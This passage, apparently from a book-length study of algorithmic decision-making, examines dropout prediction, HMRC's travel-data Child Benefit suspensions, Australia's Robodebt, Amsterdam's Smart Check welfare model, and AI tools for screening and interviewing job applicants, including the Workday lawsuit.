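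A programme aimed at schools would also miss struggling pupils at good schools. In the test data, 10% of pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not selected by the school-based model. These pupils would lose some help, though their schools would have more resources. If Wisconsin offers tutoring to a strong pupil at a weak school, it wastes a little money. The pupil in the A-level example loses much more than the pupils Wisconsin would miss, because her school's past results decide her grade.

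Neither model had information about people like Lola's neighbour. Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin pupil whose home life was sometimes unstable, thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk. She told The Markup that the people around you make the difference, and that she had people who cared about her and gave her a second chance (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023).

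### Is school failure predictable after all?

A system can rank pupils well while most of the uncertainty about each of them remains. Perdomo and colleagues present their results as evidence that dropping out is predictable, in contrast to the Fragile Families Challenge, but the two findings are closer than they look. If 11% of pupils have an on-time graduation rate of 70%, 6% have a rate of 83% and the other 83% have a rate of 97%, the variance of the outcome is about 0.063. Knowing every pupil's label reduces it to about 0.056, an R² of about 0.12. The full scores would do somewhat better than the three labels.

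Predictions are likely to be more accurate when they cover the near future and use a pupil's own past results. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026), a study of university students, reviews research in which failed courses, grades and the speed at which students earned credits predicted who would leave. One study from 2010 classified more than 80% of students correctly. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many students stayed. If 80% did, predicting that everyone would stay would be right just as often. Still, Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the time gap is short or when an earlier measure of the same outcome is a good guide to the later one. A student who has failed three courses this year is already partway to dropping out, whereas entrants in the contest had to make predictions about 15-year-olds from data that mostly ended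 at age nine.

Newer models can also use material that does not fit into columns. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study published in 2025, used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and how far they went in education. According to the study, the predictions were about as good as, or better than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment. An essay may contain facts that no survey designer thought to ask about, so schools may already hold some of the information that seems to be missing. But the study can't show which features of the essays mattered, and its results may not hold for pupils today, whose education is very different.

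### Measuring what context adds

Researchers could test this directly by collecting the contextual facts and measuring how much they improve the predictions. Lundberg and colleagues recommend experiments that vary one part of a prediction task at a time, such as the set of facts available. A school district could choose pupils at random, interview them and their relatives about things like who helps at home, and ask each pupil's teacher for a rating and a short explanation. Researchers would then train one model on the ordinary record and another on the record plus the new facts, and compare their errors for pupils left out of both training sets.

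The district would have to collect the new facts before anyone knew the outcomes, so that hindsight could not influence the answers. Researchers should add the teachers' ratings to the models separately from the interviews. If the ratings alone brought most of the improvement, people in the school already had the missing information. If only the interviews helped, the facts were knowable, but somebody had to ask for them. If neither helped, the remaining differences between pupils might be luck, or there might be too few pupils for the models to learn from the new facts. Repeating the comparison with larger samples would help distinguish these explanations.

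The size of the improvement matters too. Suppose the new facts raised the R² for grades from 0.19 to 0.29. Under the same assumptions, about 35 of every 100 pupils chosen for tutoring would really be in the bottom tenth, up from 29. A district could compare the value of reaching six more of those pupils per 100 chosen with the cost of the interviews.

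## What happens to benefit claimants when nobody checks the match?

A benefits agency can leave claimants to supply the missing facts by stopping their payments until they prove that they qualify, whereas a school that interviews pupils' relatives gathers the extra facts itself. The five positions also differ on whether the agency should do this, and the answer depends partly on how easily it could have found the facts before stopping the payments.

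### Flights in place of residence

Families can generally receive Child Benefit only while they live in the United Kingdom. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to about 6.9 million families. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so HMRC relies on people to report that they have moved abroad, and some do not. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find the people who had not reported a move.

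HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match its list of claimants against international travel data. It wanted to know whether claimants still lived in the country, and its proxy for having left was a flight out with no sign of a return for at least 12 weeks. The data came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, which show only that someone intended to travel. A parent who cancelled a holiday because of illness could therefore appear to have left. At first, the data covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and took the ferry home appeared not to have come back. So did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned across the land border with Ireland.

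HMRC knew the data alone could not establish residence. In a pilot between March and December 2024, it sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been away long enough. It removed 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If someone still had a job in the UK after supposedly leaving, HMRC closed the case and kept paying. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches.

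HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It eventually classed 61% of them as ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit investigations. A government board that oversees data sharing recommended a wider rollout based on these results.

### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC had meant to give the rollout to staff with experience of investigating tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading a payroll record takes some judgement, because a pension or a foreign employer can look like a job in Britain, and HMRC thought the task too complicated for beginners. At a workshop in May 2025, project staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. According to the National Audit Office, no senior official was responsible for approving the change, and nobody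 formally assessed its risks.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every case. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area, possibly most of them, received a 14-page form with 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. The form asked for documents such as payslips, a doctor's letter and a letter from the child's school. HMRC handled 403 calls from claimants in the week beginning 22 September and 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October.

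HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment manually. But the process did not require staff to check the record most likely to reveal a mistake. The American law on computer matching described earlier would generally have required an agency to verify the information before suspending payments.

At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries and trained the temporary staff to carry out a simplified payroll check. By the middle of November, this had cleared 5,327 claimants, 22% of the total, and HMRC had restored their payments. HMRC could have found other mistakes even more easily by comparing two dates, since some of the suspended claims were for children born after the parent's supposed absence.

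Dropping the payroll check may not have saved HMRC much work. If each check takes ten minutes, checking all 23,794 claims would have taken about 4,000 hours, or 45 minutes for each of the 5,327 families who would have kept their payments. By February 2026, HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls from claimants in the rollout. At ten minutes each, those calls would have taken about 3,750 hours, and HMRC still had to do the payroll checks.

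A payroll check does not cover self-employed people, and a parent who stays at home to look after a baby has no current payslip. An agency that relies on it will clear employees quickly and leave other eligible claimants to prove their case.

The errors in Northern Ireland needed a different remedy. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there, or 90%, were eligible. According to Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, a senior HMRC official told the committee that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But even 140 cases would probably have revealed it to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately. If 90% of those claimants were also eligible, that would be 126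 people, whereas the pilot's overall rate of 46% would predict about 64, and chance could not plausibly explain that gap.

### How many had really left?

To compare the pilot with the rollout, the National Audit Office counted everyone HMRC investigated, including people the payroll check cleared. HMRC confirmed that 54% of them were ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. Moving the payroll check cannot by itself explain the fall, because both totals include the people it cleared. The move does explain why 5,327 families lost their payments before anyone looked at their payroll records.

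Other changes make the two percentages hard to compare. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months and the rollout for absences in the previous five years, a difference that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer period can include more faulty travel records, and more people who spent a few months abroad years ago and have lived in Britain since. HMRC also began to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, which it thinks is the main reason for the lower figure. Some people who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit that way, or because the simplified payroll check was more lenient than the original.

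The "ineligible" group has the opposite problem, because it seems to include people who never replied. Under HMRC's procedure, a claimant who did not respond lost the benefit. Dunton reports that, according to HMRC, the claimants in 5,600 cases still open in January 2026 had not answered its letters or calls, so it deemed them to have left the country. The monthly figures in Marks's letter fit this. Between December and February, open enquiries fell from 10,000 to 500, while the ineligible total rose from 1,000 to 9,600 and the eligible total only from 12,800 to 13,700.

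HMRC has not published how many of the ineligible claimants never replied. Not replying is some evidence that a claimant has left the country, since someone who has moved to Spain may never see a letter sent to her old address. But a claimant may also fail to reply because she has moved within Britain, reads English poorly or is put off by the 73 questions. HMRC has then used one proxy, the lack of a reply, to confirm another, the lack of a return flight.

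The pilot's results show that the label "non-compliant" can be wrong. HMRC originally found that 933 of the 3,656 people it contacted were eligible, according to a government answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. The auditors later put the figure at 1,411. HMRC had therefore first counted at least 478 eligible people as non-compliant, more than one in six of the people it had given that label. They probably sent evidence late or asked HMRC to reconsider.

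HMRC's early figures for the rollout were wrong in the other direction. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) said that 14,994 of the 23,794 claimants had been found eligible by the end of November. In January HMRC raised this to 17,048, and newspapers and politicians quoted the resulting 71%. HMRC then discovered that the totals included cases its staff had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter from Marks. His September letter gives the corrected series.

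| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) |
| 27 July 2026 | – | 14,400 (61%) |

The best current estimate is therefore that HMRC suspended payments to about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 (39%) who were ineligible or did not show that they were eligible. The auditors' count for April was 14,156 eligible and 9,010 ineligible. They treated 507 claims under reconsideration as undecided, while HMRC seems to have counted these as ineligible, which would explain most of the difference.

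### What HMRC saved and what claimants paid

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. That is about £6,300 for each claim it stopped. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every £1 spent. This return compares what HMRC stops paying with what the government spends on investigations, so it leaves out harm to claimants, such as a lost afternoon or late rent. The savings can also include benefit stopped by mistake. If one in ten of the people classed as ineligible still lived in Britain, about £6 million of the £60 million would be benefit that their families should have received.

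HMRC repaid what it had withheld from people it found eligible, but a family may need the money on the day it is due. At 2026–27 rates, a parent with two children receives £44.95 a week. In The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, the Conservative MP Andrew Snowden warned that even a short suspension could cause a poor household to miss rent, fall into debt or depend on a food bank. The National Audit Office could not test how common this was, because HMRC had no figures on how long people had waited for payments to resume.

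HMRC pointed to the small number of complaints and to the compensation it had paid by April 2026, which was £3,200 to 51 people, less than half a per cent of the eligible claimants. But people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, so the total partly reflects how many were willing to fill in more paperwork for an average of £63.

Giving families four weeks' notice would have cost HMRC little. Benefit for two children over that time is about £180, less than 3% of the average saving from a claim that HMRC stops. For every 1,000 claims like those in the first rollout, HMRC would have paid about £70,000 to the 390 ineligible families during those weeks, and could have recovered some of it. The 610 eligible families would have had four weeks to reply before losing any benefit.

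HMRC adopted this approach when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. Staff check payroll records first. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC has excluded Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and claims for children born after the absence. It also shortened the form and stopped asking for letters from schools and doctors. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

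By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Marks writes that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% includes the 5,327 people the payroll check cleared, whom the new process would remove before opening an enquiry. Without them, the figure for the first rollout is about 51%, so the new process has not yet shown better results. These early closures also may not be typical, because in the first rollout staff confirmed eligible people sooner, and only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible.

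Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the roughly £350 million that the government announced in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC may search for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against investigating people who were abroad before their claim began. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has opened its own inquiry, and *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) invited evidence until 3 July.

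### Averaged wages in Australia

In the British case, the travel data were often wrong or incomplete. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, produced false debts even from accurate income figures. It compared the earnings benefit recipients had reported to the government with what employers had reported to the tax office.

Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. When a recipient did not supply more detail, the software divided the year's earnings equally among the 26 fortnights.

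Suppose a woman earned A$20,800 in a year. She worked for 13 fortnights at A$1,600 each, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging gives her A$800 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule, an unemployed person receives A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The software therefore calculates that she should have received A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, instead of A$600. It finds a debt of A$3,900, although she was paid the correct amount.

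Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But people who receive unemployment benefit for part of a year have usually lost or found a job, or do casual work with irregular hours. The assumption of steady earnings was therefore least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

The missing information was what a person had earned each fortnight, which was recorded on old payslips and in employers' payroll records. Before Robodebt, government staff could ask employers for this information, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that they had carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year. Under Robodebt, the government sent up to 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs that had ended years before. Staff could not have contacted employers at that rate, so the scheme could operate at that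 scale only by leaving out the fortnightly earnings.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but officials went ahead. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Cutting back on checks also lost the government money, as the inquiry reported that the scheme had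 cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million.

Evidence from the inquiry led victims to seek more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

### Who should have to find the evidence?

The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call the work of dealing with the state *administrative burden*, in their 2018 book of that name. They divide it into learning what an agency wants, complying, and the stress of the experience. A claimant who has to explain a missing return flight faces all three. They are heaviest for people who are ill, poor or unused to official forms, and an agency that ends payments when a claimant doesn't reply may treat those difficulties as signs of fraud.

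HMRC had a reasonable argument for asking claimants to do some of this work. The alternative it considered was to ask every family to confirm regularly that it still qualified. If that took ten minutes, 6.9 million families would spend 1.15 million hours on it. If each of the 14,400 eligible claimants in the first rollout spent five hours proving their case, the total would be 72,000 hours. Targeting takes much less of claimants' time overall, but it concentrates the work on people who have done nothing wrong, and they also lose income if their payments are suspended.

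The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place responsibility for an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The same idea suggests who should check each part of a match. HMRC can look up a payroll record or a child's date of birth in minutes, so it should do so. It can't easily discover that a family cancelled a trip because a grandmother was ill, but the parents can explain that in a sentence. HMRC can sensibly ask them if they keep their benefit while they answer and it doesn't demand more proof than the case needs.

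Some facts are expensive for anyone to check, as defenders of data matching can fairly point out. A visit to every flagged address would use up much of the money saved, and claimants could still arrange to be at home that day. But the decisive facts in both scandals were not expensive to check. HMRC already held the payroll records, and the Australian government already knew how to contact employers. The disagreement is harder to settle when an agency must decide which people to investigate in the first place, as Amsterdam tried to do with a predictive model.

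### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun (MIT Technology Review, 2025), follows the city's attempt to use a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and many investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped the model would choose more accurately and with less bias, so that fewer honest applicants would be investigated.

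The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see why it had flagged someone. A person then investigated the flagged application, and a flag could not by itself cause a refusal. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represented welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

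The developers trained Smart Check on the results of more than 3,000 earlier investigations. In the first tests, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers then gave some training cases more weight and others less, until most of this difference disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on new applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It also had a new bias, as it was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city had said it would continue only if the model was fair and effective, so it ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000.

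Selective labels may explain part of the failure. The city knew the results only for people caseworkers had thought worth investigating, who probably differed from ordinary applicants. A model can appear fair on such data but be unfair across all applicants. The adjustment also corrected a difference in the old cases that may not have been the same in the new ones.

Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot was useful because it tested the model as the city meant to use it, and officials had decided beforehand what would count as failure. HMRC tested a process that included a payroll check and a 12-month search, then introduced one without either, so its good results in 2024 were a poor guide to what would happen in 2025. But ending Smart Check left Amsterdam with its original problem, since caseworkers still chose whom to investigate.

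### A better pilot

An agency could measure the effect of a check by assigning it at random. Suppose HMRC took 2,000 new matches and sent each claimant a letter with a month to reply, while continuing to pay. For a randomly chosen half, staff would first look at payroll records and telephone the claimant. No family would lose money because of the experiment before having a chance to reply, and the two groups would differ only in the extra check. HMRC's pilot and first rollout differed in the search period, the staff, the form and the standard of proof, so nobody can separate the effects of these differences.

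The agency would then count what happened to eligible people as carefully as it counts savings. If it wrongly suspended 300 families in the group that only got a letter and 180 in the group that got the check, the check would have protected 120 families, a difference far too large to be due to chance. At 20 minutes a claim, the check would have taken 333 hours, or just under three hours for each family protected. The agency should also ask a sample of families in both groups how long they spent on forms and whether they missed a bill. Otherwise it could mistake work it had passed on to claimants for a gain in efficiency.

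Researchers would also have to find out where the people who never replied were living. They could choose 100 of them at random, regardless of what the agency had already decided about them, and ask schools and doctors or visit their homes. If 15 of the 100 were living in Britain, the true share among everyone who never replied would probably be between 9% and 23%. HMRC could apply that range to its figures for ineligible claims and savings, and restore benefits to any eligible families it found.

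## Does collecting more information about job applicants help?

HMRC could have avoided suspending payments to more than 5,000 families by checking payroll records it already held. An employer seldom has comparable records on job applicants, so it has to collect more information from them or from other sources. People who trust formulas expect additional relevant facts to improve predictions, but critics of measurement expect many of these facts to be further proxies, which intrude on applicants' privacy without showing who would do the job well.

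### Résumé filters

In *Hidden Workers*, Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) studied people whom ordinary hiring practices exclude. They surveyed more than 8,000 such workers and more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, according to American City & County's *Recruiting ‘hidden workers’ can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity*. The Harvard Gazette (2021) reports their estimate that 27 million people in the United States are willing and able to fill vacancies, but that employers usually reject their applications at once. In a later report under the same title, Fuller, Raman and Hintermann argue that employers with better hiring practices could recruit many carers eager to return to work.

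Software does much of the early sorting of applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites the 2021 report's finding that 94% of employers used some automated tool to filter or rank applicants. Yet *Hidden Workers and Workforce Transition* (Fuller, 2022) shows that most of the employers said they could not find the candidates they needed. The employers gave these answers in January and February 2020. The answers suggest that employers were rejecting people they could have used, but a survey can't show how well those people would have done in the jobs.

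Newer tools compare whole applications with a job description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, which has separate features for comparing a résumé with the job posting, measuring how well an application fits the vacancy, and finding suitable past applicants. Each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, so we can't tell from this list how many employers now penalise a gap in a résumé. More automation is likely, since 66% of recruiters in a LinkedIn survey planned to increase their use of AI for screening interviews in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*.

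### Giving uncertain applicants a chance

An employer can learn more about applicants without adding anything to its application form. A conventional model learns from people the employer chose in the past, so if recruiters seldom interviewed anyone with an employment gap, the model has little data about such people. If its first estimate for them is too low, the employer may never interview enough of them to correct it.

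Li and colleagues tested an algorithm that ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances. In simplified form,

score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose success means being hired after an interview, and the bonus is one standard error. An employer has interviewed 500 people without a gap and hired 225, so its estimate for them is 45%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. It has interviewed only five people with a gap and hired two, so its estimate for them is 40%, with a standard error of about 22 points. A conventional model compares only the estimates, so it ranks applicants without a gap higher. The exploring algorithm adds the bonus to each estimate, so it ranks applicants with a gap higher, by 62% to 47%.

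After the employer has interviewed 100 people with a gap, their bonus is only about 5 points. If it hired 50 of them, their score is about 55% and they stay ahead. If it hired 30, their score is about 35% and they fall behind, but the employer now has good evidence for preferring other applicants.

The researchers applied a more elaborate version to 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

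| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional model, but it still did far better than the recruiters. It also selected many more Black and Hispanic applicants, although the researchers did not instruct it to seek diversity. Both algorithms selected more women than the recruiters did.

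The company never used either algorithm. Because of selective labels, Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done from interviewed applicants with similar records. The estimate would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something important that was missing from the data. But recruiters never met the applicants at this stage and saw little beyond the same résumé information. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. The strict recruiters' choices should have done better if recruiters were good at spotting strong applicants.

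Being hired is also a proxy, because it depends on the judgment of interviewers, who may undervalue some good candidates. The researchers had job performance ratings for only a few employees. The ratings partly supported the algorithms, but the researchers call this evidence noisy.

Exploration provides outcome data on more kinds of applicants, but it adds no new facts about any individual applicant. An interviewer can ask for such facts, including the reason for an employment gap.

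### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Computers can now interview job applicants by telephone. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and the rest to a choice between the two.

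The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covers up to 14 topics and allows follow-up questions. The guide tells interviewers to ask about gaps in employment. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, an increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, only 15% had predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, while 36% had predicted fewer.

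Recruiters may have made more offers because they were more lenient towards applicants they had not interviewed themselves, rather than because they had better information. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave those applicants higher marks. But lower standards alone should have made the new staff more likely to leave early. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were instead 6% more likely to be employed a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new employees were no less productive.

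The transcripts partly explain this. On average, the AI covered more topics than the recruiters did, and 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of theirs. The revised paper argues that the AI interviews were more consistent but still responded to what each applicant said. When dozens of recruiters conduct interviews, what the employer learns about an applicant depends partly on who happened to question her. This is the kind of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe, but it arises while the facts are being collected, before anyone judges them.

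The experiment suggests that an automated system can collect context that a résumé filter would miss. When a carer has a gap between jobs, the filter has only the dates, but a voice agent can ask her about the gap and include her answer in the record the recruiter reads. The researchers did not measure the effect of that question separately, so the improvement could have come from other topics, such as pay or working at night.

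About 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of interviews. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Whether people stay for a month is a useful measure of success for a call centre that loses many staff in their first months, but an employer looking for an engineer needs a different one.

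### What an interview adds to a résumé

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested AI interviews for technical jobs in *Better Together*. They advertised four posts and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, which 1,108 completed. Recruiters saw a résumé and a keyword-based score for each of these people. For a randomly chosen group, they also saw a report with the AI's ratings of the applicant's skills. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters had shortlisted, without seeing the reports or knowing which applicants had one.

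Of the applicants shortlisted with the help of the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. With only 140 people on the shortlists, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for a junior post, the difference was 20 points, but this was based on 70 finalists and could more easily be due to chance.

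The second experiment also shows that résumé scores give employers little information. More than 35 applicants in each group had a perfect score, but recruiters could shortlist only 35 per group. About 21% of applicants who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but, by the AI's assessment, could not answer any question about it correctly. An independent developer reviewed 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI in 96% of cases about whether an applicant had shown any knowledge of a skill. This is evidence that the AI can detect false claims, but not necessarily that it can distinguish junior from senior skill.

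The AI report improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés contained the least information. Using past data from the same platform, the researchers predicted who would pass a final interview. In random pairs of junior candidates where one passed and the other did not, a model without the report gave the passing candidate the better score 62% of the time, compared with 79% for a model with the report. For more senior posts, the figure rose from 78% to 86%.

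All these results use another interview as the measure of success. Someone who talks well may impress both the AI and the hiring manager without being better at the job. The researchers had no data on job performance, and two of them work for micro1, the company that sells the interview software.

### Applicants who leave or lie

Three-quarters of the applicants whom Aka and colleagues invited did not complete the AI interview. The researchers describe a similar problem in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026). Applicants for American technology jobs were about 53% less likely to continue if they had to record answers for an AI to assess than if they faced no interview at that stage. The best-qualified applicants and women were particularly likely to drop out. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), an online experiment, fewer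 people applied when a language model would help evaluate them, even if a human was also involved. The effect was stronger for women.

But applicants don't always avoid AI. In the Philippines, 78% of those offered a choice preferred the voice agent to a recruiter. The calls there lasted 10 to 20 minutes and were much less demanding than recording answers alone or taking a 40-minute technical interview.

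Aka and colleagues think that completing the interview is partly a sign of motivation. Five months later, 22% of those who had completed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not. Completing the interview may reflect motivation on average, but a carer who can't find 40 quiet minutes may want the job just as much.

Such losses can increase the employer's mistakes, as the example of the 200 applicants with a gap in their résumés shows. If everyone explains the gap truthfully and the employer accepts only the carers, it makes 52 mistakes. If the interview makes 60 of the 120 carers drop out, the employer loses 42 people who would have succeeded. Counting each of them as a mistake brings the total to 76. The employer wouldn't see this in its own figures, because 70% of the carers it hired would still succeed.

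Lies have a similar effect. Suppose all the carers complete the interview, but half of the 80 people dismissed for poor work falsely claim to have been caring for a relative, and the employer believes them. The employer again makes 76 mistakes. If all 80 lie successfully, it makes 100, as many as when it rejected everyone with a gap. Follow-up questions can make lying harder, and an employer can ask for references. Applicants can lie to human interviewers too, but a popular AI interviewer asks thousands of people similar questions, and they can share the answers that work.

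### Video, work logs and online traces

Software can gather information about an applicant without asking her anything, by analysing how she speaks on video, the messages she sent at work or her activity online. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* explains four points at which the step from such data to a conclusion about a person can fail. For example, an applicant may have been slow to answer her colleagues' emails. First, the email server has no record of the conversations in the corridor that made a reply unnecessary. Second, software reduces her messages to only a few numbers, such as an average response time. Third, a model compares these numbers with a label such as a manager's rating, which may be a poor measure of her work. Fourth, someone interprets the result as a lack of motivation, when the cause may be illness, a heavy workload or a different time zone.

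The preprint also cites a study that measured the same behaviours with surveys and with smartphone data. For several behaviours, the two measures were barely correlated. This is a reason not to assume that digital records are more reliable than surveys, though it doesn't show that the phone data were wrong, since people also misremember what they did.

If developers test each new source of information by whether it improves predictions of supervisors' ratings, they will keep sources that reproduce the supervisors' bias. This happened with the column for preferred hours in the example of part-time staff. A large collection of data about applicants' online activity gives a model many more ways to reproduce such a bias, and most are harder to notice than a column labelled "hours".

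Asking questions can also intrude on privacy. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers to ask about disabilities before making a job offer, but an open question about a gap in employment may lead an applicant to describe her cancer treatment. The employer then has a transcript of something it should not take into account. The applicant at least knows what she has said, and she can choose to say only that she had a health problem and has recovered, whereas she has no such control over data gathered from her phone or browser.

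### The case against Workday

Applicants in two American lawsuits make opposite complaints about the information in hiring systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants object partly to what an employer may infer from an unexplained gap. In the case against Eightfold, another software company, applicants allege that the system collects too much about them and keeps the results secret.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023, saying its software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest of the case continue because the law might treat Workday as an employer. The remaining claims mainly concern *disparate impact*, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally.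 In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers explain the plaintiffs' theory that Workday's tools rely on past hiring data and apply common screening logic for many employers.

In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software rejects people using "proxy indicators", including employment gaps, which may affect people who have been ill or disabled. Workday told ITPro that the claims are false, that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that its technology considers only job qualifications. But a filter can disadvantage disabled people without any data on disability. If 30% of disabled applicants and 10% of others have a gap, an employer that rejects everyone with a gap will reject disabled applicants three times as often for that reason.

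Duane Morris points out that the June decision settled only which claims could proceed. The judge also let applicants from outside California sue under the state's anti-discrimination law, because they alleged that Workday ran the screening from its headquarters there.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a group claim for age discrimination. People aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 were eligible, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), and more than 15,000 joined. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for class status covering age, sex, disability and race, because suing one by one would be too expensive.

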